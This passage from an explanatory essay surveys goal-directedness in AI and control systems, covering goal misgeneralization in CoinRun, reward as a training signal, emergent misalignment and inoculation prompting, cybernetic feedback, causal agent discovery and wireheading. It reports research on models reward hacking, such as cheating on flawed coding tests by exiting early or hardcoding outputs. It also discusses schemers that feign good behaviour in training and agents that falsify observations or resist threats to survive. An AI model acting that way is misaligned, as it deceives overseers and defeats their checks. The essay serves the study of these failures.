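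*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this precise by defining a training environment as *ambiguous* between objectives U and U′ if they have exactly the same best policies for every distribution of situations used in training. More practice in the same mazes can't settle which objective an agent has learned if the same actions are best for both objectives there. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof doesn't show which objective a real agent is likely to learn, because that depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

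Hubinger and colleagues also compare evolution to a base optimizer that produced human brains, which plan for objectives of their own. Evolution selects for reproduction, but a couple may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the comparison won't survive close scrutiny and use it mainly to show that such a mismatch is possible. They also say it is unclear whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent objective, or whether search would be enough. Their definition therefore covers one kind of goal representation, an objective that a search uses, and a trained network may pursue an outcome without one.

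### What reward does to a policy

People often assume that an agent trained with reward ends up wanting reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument concerns what reward does during training. In *policy-gradient* methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, the agent acts and the algorithm then adjusts its weights. The simplest version of the rule is:

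change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the total reward that followed the action, and α is a small number that keeps the steps short. A larger reward makes the weights move further. The policy can repeat the action next time without receiving the reward as an input or representing it.

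Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the action were probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns how the button works, it won't necessarily want to press it.

The natural objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward. In the maze with red doors, for example, training would favour agents that seek reward, doors or red things. He also appeals to evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues do.

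Some theorems guarantee that a learner will learn the best policy for its reward. They rely on conditions such as the learner trying every action or estimating the value of every state, but real learners never try most of the actions available to them. Turner points out that a person who met such conditions would inevitably become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world.

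This reply shows that being trained on reward doesn't imply wanting reward, but the same doubt applies to every other guess about what the system wants. Training doesn't favour an interest in clearing rubbish over an interest in anything else that always went with it. Turner's further prediction, that reward will be at most a secondary motive, depends on assumptions about what a network computes early in training, and he says he isn't certain of them. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its surroundings. A system that chooses plans by predicting their reward does represent reward, and some agents may come to seek the reward signal itself.

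### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to test whether an agent learns the goal that its reward describes. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

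Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the training reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of ability instead. The reward function wasn't at fault, since it gave reward only for coins throughout.

The success rate alone could have hidden the failure, because an agent on its way to the right-hand wall often runs into the coin by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive, so its score doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek coins.

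The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. After either change, moving to the far right no longer always earned the reward.

The original agent could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

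The network also contained a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy during training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Anyone who treated these estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The experiment shows that an agent can competently pursue something that was not part of its reward function. It doesn't show that the agent planned to get anywhere. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and a policy could move right without representing any place to the right.

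Later researchers have sought better ways to identify and predict what agents learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes, then also scored them with a second reward, never used in training, for reaching a particular corner. The scores suggested that agents that missed the cheese were still competent at reaching the corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 new environments, to see whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue.

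### What language models learn from the same examples

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of CoinRun. In its biased training questions, the correct answer is always option A, so rewarding correct answers also rewards choosing A. The trained model chooses answers by their position, even though, as with the coin, the reward was correct for every training example.

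A language model's instructions can also change what it learns from the same examples. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tried to prevent this by adding an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted trait, then leaving it out when testing the model. Instructions that mentioned malice almost completely prevented the broader bad behaviour, while instructions that only mentioned being evil were somewhat less effective.

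*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation. Suppose the training data push a model to give a certain kind of bad response 80% of the time. If the model would normally give it 1% of the time, training has to make it 80 times more likely. If an instruction to behave badly already raises the figure to 40%, training only has to double it. On a logarithmic scale,

log 80 = log 40 + log 2,

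so the instruction accounts for log 40 and training has to account for only log 2. There is then less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

The remedy doesn't remove what the model learned. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that telling a treated model "You write secure code" could still bring out the broader misalignment.

Written reassurance seems to work less well than instructions. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on flawed coding tests as compatible with good values. They also trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hinted that it could cheat by writing a program that exits before the tests run, or one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

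In these experiments, the models learned behaviour that went well beyond the responses that training encouraged. But a tendency to behave badly in many situations isn't necessarily a goal. The models might have learned to imitate a certain kind of character without representing any outcome that all the bad behaviour would bring about.

### Whether a mind has a goal slot

A thermostat has a separate part that specifies its target. In the fixed-score player, that part is the few lines of code that score finished games. The table has no such part, so a programmer would have to rewrite most of its entries to make it play for a different result.

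In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people who write about AI risk often picture an advanced AI as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine contains the AI's knowledge and its ability to reason about means and ends, and changing the content of the slot points the same engine at a different goal. Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. In *messy* goal-directedness, behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and abilities.

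People seem to use both explicit reasoning and rules of thumb. Someone can work out how to do a task they have never done before, which suggests a mechanism that can serve many goals. But a person may also grab a cookie when passing the jar, without having wanted one before. Carlsmith expects the need to handle varied surroundings to favour explicit reasoning, and the need for speed in familiar surroundings to favour rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts would fail in another market.

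He illustrates messiness with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally strong and intelligent, and Bob tries his best, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. With a clean goal slot, Bob could direct all his abilities at the job, as Fred does.

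The example is relevant to *schemers*, AI systems that would behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. If a system's goals and abilities are tangled together, a schemer might perform worse than a system that values the task itself. It would also be harder for training to turn an ordinary system into a schemer by changing one small part. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction between clean and messy, and treats it as a matter of degree.

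The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), asks what determines a mind's effects on the world. Answering "the whole mind" is like handing someone a computer when they ask where it does addition. Running the mind, observing its effects and adjusting it until they are right works only if somebody can check every case, which is impossible even for a program that sorts lists.

Benson-Tilsen wants to find something that determines a mind's final effects, is smaller than the mind itself, and has a form that a person could understand and set. It could be an object, such as a box containing a utility function, but it could also be a virtue that the mind holds to or a process like a parliamentary debate. He allows that some minds may contain no such thing.

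Even a clean goal slot depends on the rest of the system to represent a goal. If someone unscrews the thermostat's dial and leaves it on a table, it still points to 20, but it no longer specifies a temperature for anything. The dial represented a goal only because the rest of the device compared its setting with the sensor's reading and switched the heating accordingly.

A coding agent's instructions are the nearest thing it has to a slot for a goal, since one new sentence can redirect the same model and tools to a different task. But instructions don't determine everything the agent does. The models in *Inoculation Prompting* had tendencies that came from training, and an instruction to write secure code could trigger the unwanted ones.

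## Feedback and information flow in goal pursuit

A thermostat compares the temperature set on its dial with the one its sensor measures and acts on the difference. Engineers call this *negative feedback*. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that purposeful behaviour depends on it. They reasoned that for a system to reach a goal, signals from the goal must direct its behaviour at some time. Their claim is about the information that goal-directed behaviour needs, whereas Braithwaite and Nagel later described the pattern it shows.

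### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour from the outside, by relating an object's effects on its surroundings to their effects on it:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, and *passive* if it doesn't. A thrown stone and a soaring bird are both passive.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with something else. Otherwise it is random.
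- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if feedback guides it along the way.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the object aims at where its goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, since the thrower has to foresee two paths.

A torpedo that seeks its target counts as purposeful, but a clock doesn't. Although somebody built the clock for a purpose, its movement isn't directed toward any final condition.

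Rosenblueth and colleagues used "feedback" to mean that an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. When feedback is poor, a machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way and finally miss. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, who spill a glass of water because their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

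The paper isn't entirely consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. In one example, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins could alter the movement. This example could fit the first claim, because the snake saw the frog beforehand and so received a signal at some time. Another example is harder to fit, because it involves a machine set to hit a shining object although it can't detect light. In that case the signal presumably reached whoever aimed the machine.

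### Taylor's criticism and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticized the paper's definitions. He pointed out that, under its definition of behavior, a motionless object "behaves" if other things move around it. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the paper never explains, and in the ordinary sense the two hands of a clock are correlated, though neither is the other's goal. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Finally, a goal can send signals only if it exists, so the paper's account has trouble with a cat waiting at an empty mousehole.

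In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper, even the statement that a system may reach a final condition. They also complained that he had offered no account of purpose, which they thought weakened his criticisms. Taylor denied that it did, but then supplied an account based on desires and beliefs. He allowed that these could be tacit, so that a man whose chair collapses under him can be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

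Examples such as torpedoes could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether purpose requires anything like a desire. But Taylor's doubt about picking out the goal does reveal a weakness in the 1943 paper, which defines the error that guides an object as the difference between its present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". An observer therefore has to choose the goal before calculating the error. The definition would depend less on the observer if the system contained its own standard for comparison.

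### What a feedback loop controls

Many feedback devices do contain such a standard, which engineers call a *reference value*. Suppose a heater's output varies smoothly, unlike that of the on-off thermostat. It works in a loop:

1. A sensor produces a reading, p.
2. The device subtracts the reading from the reference value, r, to get the error, r − p.
3. The heater warms the room by an amount proportional to the error, G × (r − p) degrees, where G is the *gain*.
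4. The warmer air changes the reading, and the loop repeats.

Let d be the temperature the room would have without heating. The loop settles where p = d + G(r − p), which gives

p = (d + Gr) / (1 + G).

With r at 20 °C and G at 99, when the weather raises d from 5 to 15 °C, the sensor reading rises only from 19.85 to 19.95 °C, while the heater's contribution falls from 14.85 to 4.95 °C. An observer who recorded only the heater's output would learn a lot about the weather but very little about the target.

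The American control theorist William Powers built a theory of behaviour on this fact in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that organisms control their perceptions rather than their behaviour, varying their actions to keep those perceptions near reference values. A driver in a gusty wind constantly moves the steering wheel to keep the view of the lane the same. In Powers's *perceptual control theory*, loops form a hierarchy, and higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. The driver's decision to overtake, for example, changes the reference value for the car's position in the lane.

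The lamp beside the sensor illustrates his point. If it adds three degrees at the sensor when d is 5, the loop settles with a reading of 19.88 °C and a room temperature of 16.88 °C. The loop maintains the reading while the room gets cold. Powers proposed finding out what a system controls by disturbing one variable at a time and checking whether the system cancels the disturbance. Sweeping up the woodpecker's chips was such a test.

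His theory also improves on the idea of "signals from the goal". The reference value is inside the system, and the sensor only has to measure the current state. The cat could therefore have a reference value for a caught mouse even when there is no mouse. A technician could find the heater's reference value by opening the case, without first deciding what the heater is for.

However, a system with such a loop may aim at something beyond its perceptions. Anyone acting on the outside world has to rely on some perception of it. The equation is equally true of a heater whose maker cared about the room's temperature and one whose maker cared about the sensor's reading, so it doesn't determine whether the reference value is about the room or the sensor.

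### Limits on regulation

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, asked how good a regulator can possibly be. His *law of requisite variety* concerns the number of different disturbances, responses and outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls it perhaps the most famous principle of cybernetics. Suppose that two different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the regulator responds to both in the same way. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator then needs a separate response for each disturbance. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula

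V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) measure the variety of the disturbances, the regulator's responses and the outcomes. K is the variety that *buffering* removes without any response, as a thick wall evens out the weather. If we measure variety in bits, eight disturbances make 3 bits and two responses make 1 bit. Without buffering, at least 2 bits remain, or four different outcomes.

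The same page criticises Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. A bacterium has just two actions, moving randomly more or less, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Many of its random paths lead somewhere safe, so different disturbances need not lead to different outcomes, contrary to the starting assumption of Ashby's law.

A large repertoire also doesn't help a regulator that lacks the information to choose the right response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* mentions a second reading of the law, in which the information available to a regulator limits how much appropriate selection it can perform. Two physicists later proved a precise limit of this kind.

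Their measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. The *mutual information* I(X;C) between the system's state X and the controller's state C is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Let X′ be the system's state after the controller acts. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed that

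H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest reduction in the system's uncertainty that the available actions could achieve without observation. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Once the controller is in a particular state c, it simply performs the action that goes with c, as a blind controller could. The action can't remove more than ΔH_open from whatever uncertainty is left, so

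H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.

The same holds on average over all the controller's states. The average uncertainty left after an observation, H(X|C), equals H(X) − I(X;C), and someone who doesn't know the controller's state is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does. Together, these two facts give the bound.

The term ΔH_open matters because some actions reduce uncertainty without any observation. Pressing a reset button puts a computer into the same state whatever state it was in before, so a controller that can't see the state can still remove all the uncertainty. If every action merely rearranges the possible states, ΔH_open is zero, and the controller can reduce uncertainty only by using observations.

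A controller can fall short of the bound by wasting information. Suppose it corrects a randomly varying quantity using a sensor whose noise is as large as the variation itself, and both follow bell curves. The sensor supplies half a bit of information about the quantity. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it replaces the original variation with equally large sensor noise and gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd's improved rule subtracts half the reading, which reduces uncertainty about the quantity by the full half bit.

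The bound also covers only a single step of control, whereas a thermostat runs for years. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak. That version ignores what earlier measurements contribute to the current action, so it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound.

### Four seats and one bit

A round table has four seats, numbered 0 to 3 in order, and a rotating tray with one dish on it. Someone spins the tray, and the dish is equally likely to stop at any seat, so the disturbance is 2 bits. A device can then rotate the tray by any number of quarter turns. Its sensor reports only whether the dish is at one of seats 0 and 1 or one of seats 2 and 3, which is 1 bit.

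Ann sits at seat 0, and the device is supposed to bring her the dish. Its best rule is to leave the tray alone if the dish is at 0 or 1, and to turn it halfway round if the dish is at 2 or 3. The dish then ends up at seat 0 or seat 1 with equal probability, so Ann gets it half the time.

No other rule would leave less uncertainty. A turn never moves two of the four possible positions to the same place, so ΔH_open is zero and the outcome must keep at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit of uncertainty. After either report, the dish could be at two seats, and any turn takes those to two different seats, so two outcomes remain possible.

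Now suppose the device is meant to serve Ben, who sits at seat 2. It leaves the dish alone at seat 2 or 3 and otherwise turns the tray halfway round. The disturbance is still 2 bits, the sensor still supplies 1, and the outcome still keeps 1, but the dish now never reaches Ann. A device built to keep food away from Ann could follow the same rule.

This works for any target, because entropy depends on how probability is spread over the outcomes, not on which outcomes they are. Touchette and Lloyd's controllers include a target value, which they set to zero "for simplicity". Setting it to 5 would shift the results without changing any entropy. Such measures therefore show how much control is possible, but not what it is for. Touchette and Lloyd also say that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

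Tracing the information can still rule out some targets. If nothing in a thermostat carries information about humidity, the thermostat isn't correcting the humidity by feedback.

### Diagrams with decisions and utilities

Unlike these measures, a *causal influence diagram* marks which variable a system chooses and which one it is trying to improve. Google DeepMind (2022) explains that squares represent decisions, diamonds represent utilities, and solid arrows show what influences what. Dashed arrows are information links, which show what the agent knows when it decides.

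In a diagram of the thermostat, a dashed arrow would run from the sensor reading to the switch, and a solid arrow from the switch to the later temperature of the room. The diamond, which marks the utility, is harder to place. One person could put it on the room's temperature and another on the sensor's reading, but each would be assuming what the goal is.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted to replace such assumptions with experiments. They define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

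Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter can now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. After enough trials to learn about either change, the mouse should start choosing left. Its choice is therefore a decision.

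A further test separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, wherever it goes. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The cheese still matters when nothing else depends on it, so it is the utility. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that draws the diagram from experimental results. They prove the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can change how each variable depends on its causes.

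The algorithm can reveal a goal that is missing from a hand-drawn diagram. Some researchers had proposed making recommendation systems safer by rewarding them for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions. In the usual diagram, such a system appears to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if developers build the click model from past users' data, a change in how recommendations affect opinions also changes the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. By the criterion, the system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

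### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that its heater is changed to cool the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the device on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. Its policy is still "on when cold", so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

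Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy no longer changes once training ends. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This wider view has a drawback for AI safety, because a test that includes the creation process identifies something close to the system's purpose, which may differ from the outcome the finished system pursues. The process that trained the CoinRun agent responded to where the coins were, since placing a few of them randomly produced a different policy. The criterion would therefore identify coins as the goal of the training process and agent together, but the finished agent ran past the coins to the end of the level.

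*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction without including the designers. It requires an agent to have a "policy generator" that works out courses of action from its goals and observations. This excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps other software in a specified condition much as a thermostat keeps a room warm, because its policy is fixed. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must process its input through an irreversible transformation that can adapt over time. A thermostat's transformation is irreversible, because many temperatures produce the same signal, "on", but it doesn't adapt.

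### Adaptation in language-model agents

A coding agent's weights are usually fixed while it works, as in the frozen policies that fail the test. Yet if it reads that the command for running tests now deletes them, it will probably use a different command. Its policy has not changed if "policy" means the rule that takes everything it has read and gives its next action, but it has changed if "policy" means the rule it follows in this folder now that it knows about the command.

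*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that there is no neutral answer to whether something is an agent, because one first has to choose its boundary, how to decide whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues similarly concede that what their algorithm labels a utility depends on the variables in the model. If a model of the thermostat and its designers leaves out the occupant's comfort, the algorithm will label the room's temperature a utility. The researcher Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents*, the forum post that announced the work, said that the criterion works well when a model neatly separates ordinary variables from the rules that govern them. With a coding agent, someone has to decide how to separate them.

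The criterion also assumes that the agent knows about the change, but real agents often don't. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested language-model agents in environments that changed partway through. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, the agents gave identical assessments before and after the change, and for GPT-6-Luna the figure was 65.6%. These agents had apparently failed to notice the change, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had known. An experimenter who sees no adaptation should therefore first check whether the agent noticed the change.

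### Later work on the criterion

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the criterion as its definition of agency for AI systems, partly because it concerns how a system functions rather than what it experiences. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) revise the criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They point out that anything counts as maximising a constant utility, since every action scores the same, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs in at least two of the circumstances an experimenter could set up.

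They also address a puzzle about the *actor-critic* method, which pairs an actor that chooses actions with a critic like the one in the CoinRun network. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents: an actor that tries to get high scores from the critic, and a critic that tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither tries to maximise the reward itself, although the whole system pursues it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler diagram, with one agent maximising reward, was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument that the simpler model faithfully summarises the causal relations in the detailed one, so a combined system can have a goal that none of its parts has.

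Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can also make the reverse error. It treats a person and a robot as a single agent if the two share the same utility.

An experimenter can know which variable an agent cares about without knowing what the agent wants from it. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one trying to increase it and the other to reduce it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at which way each agent's policy changes when, for example, a bicycle factory becomes easier to open.

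Adaptation can also reveal something about what an agent represents internally. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) established that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A system that passed Kenton and colleagues' test in enough different situations would then have to represent how its actions affect the world. But a causal model does not specify a target outcome, since the two agents who disagree about bicycles could share the same one.

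## Wanting an outcome and wanting to believe in it

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people whatever experiences they liked. Someone connected to it might have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe it was really happening. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to spend their lives in the machine, and concluded that something besides experience matters to them.

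People might also refuse because they distrust the machine or prefer the life they are used to, so a refusal doesn't prove much by itself. But the architect who wants to build a cathedral has a more specific reason to refuse. She can work out before she gets in that she would believe her cathedral was standing when it didn't exist. Someone whose goal was to *believe* that they had built a cathedral would not have this reason, and the machine might be their quickest way to succeed.

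### Ten cups of coffee

Suppose a kitchen robot has a counter that normally goes up by one each time it makes a cup of coffee. The robot can either make 10 cups, or make none, set the counter to 1,000, and alter its memory so that it will remember making 1,000 cups. It knows exactly what each plan would do.

| | Make coffee | Alter the counter and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Real cups | 10 | 0 |
| Counter reading | 10 | 1,000 |
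| Cups the robot later believes it made | 10 | 1,000 |

A robot that maximises the counter reading compares 10 with 1,000 and alters the counter. A robot that maximises its own later belief does the same. A robot that uses its present model of the kitchen to predict the number of real cups compares 10 with 0, so it makes coffee. It can also predict that altering the counter would leave it convinced that it had made 1,000 cups, but it doesn't count that false memory in the plan's favour.

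The first two robots choose differently if they can alter the counter but not their memories. The counter-maximiser still alters the counter. The belief-maximiser makes the 10 cups, because if it altered the counter, it would remember doing so and believe that it had made no coffee.

All three robots plan with their present model, and they differ only in which quantity they use it to predict. Let N be the number of real cups. The third robot maximises its present expectation of N, and the belief-maximiser maximises its present expectation of what its later estimate of N will be. If the later estimate comes from correct reasoning about honest evidence, including an accurate memory, the two are equal:

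E_now[E_later[N]] = E_now[N].

A robot can't expect honest evidence to raise its estimate on average, so the two robots rank plans identically unless one of the plans would interfere with the evidence or the memory. Someone might watch the belief-maximiser make coffee every morning for a year and see no sign that it would accept the experience machine.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations. They imagined a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify what it receives from its environment. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a program for the box. The box applies the program to the observation the environment produces, then passes the result to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

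Their agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer can run. They considered four types:

- A *reinforcement-learning agent* values reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to give it a reward of 1 every time.
- A *goal-seeking agent* values reaching a goal as soon as possible, but its observations alone determine whether it has reached the goal. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that qualifies.
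- A *prediction-seeking agent* values correct predictions of its next observation. It programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.
- A *knowledge-seeking agent* values observations that rule out possibilities about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because the box would hide the environment that it is trying to learn about.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward will be 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since rewards can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

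P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be just over two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be.

These results are presented as arguments, not complete proofs, and they depend heavily on how the agents are defined. The goal-seeking agent resembles someone who wants to *see* a cathedral, so its use of the box doesn't show that every agent with a goal would use it. Training with reward also doesn't necessarily produce the first type of agent, since a trained policy may not value reward at all.

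An agent that deludes itself can still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite an agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves just like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it can keep giving itself the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

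Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But a knowledge-seeking robot would make coffee only when it could learn something by doing so. Most designers want an agent that pursues a particular outcome and leaves the delusion box alone.

### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a design that might achieve this. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the environment according to that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of his sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He uses his model of them to judge that they are reasonably happy, without observing their happiness at that moment.

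Formally, let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, q its model, and z a possible history of the hidden states in the model. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z. The agent considers each hidden history that might lie behind what it has seen, scores it, and weights the score by its probability.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that takes a new random position every four steps and stays there in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average score is

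(3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If the agent constantly feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and its score averages 0.5. The score depends on the switch, which false observations don't change, so the agent has a reason to keep observing accurately. Hibbard admits that this reason would disappear in a perfectly predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

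He supports the design with two examples rather than a general proof. In both, the history includes everything the agent has done, so an agent that falsifies its observations still knows it did. The examples therefore cover a robot that resets its counter but not one that rewrites its memory.

It also matters which part of the world the utility function is about. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward an agent would receive without interference from the reward it observes, and treats the distortion between them as part of the state of the world. A utility function over states could then value the distortion itself. The kitchen counter is part of the world, like the cups, so "the counter reads 1,000" describes a state of the world. A utility function that mentions only the counter would leave the robot with the same problem as before.

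A designer has to specify the right part of the world before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's design, the utility function begins as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent searches its learned model for a match, which it may not find. As Hibbard describes it, Daniel Dewey's (2011) design handles the designer's uncertainty differently, by starting the agent with a pool of possible utility functions and having it learn from experience how much weight to give each one.

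### Judging the future by present standards

Suppose the robot could also rewrite its own utility function, so that an empty kitchen was worth 1,000 points. Whether it would do this depends on which utility function it uses to judge the result. Let U₀ be its present function, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the functions it will have at later steps. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the states of the kitchen, the robot could maximise either of these:

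- by later standards, E[U₁(S₁) + U₂(S₂) + …]
- by present standards, E[U₀(S₁) + U₀(S₂) + …]

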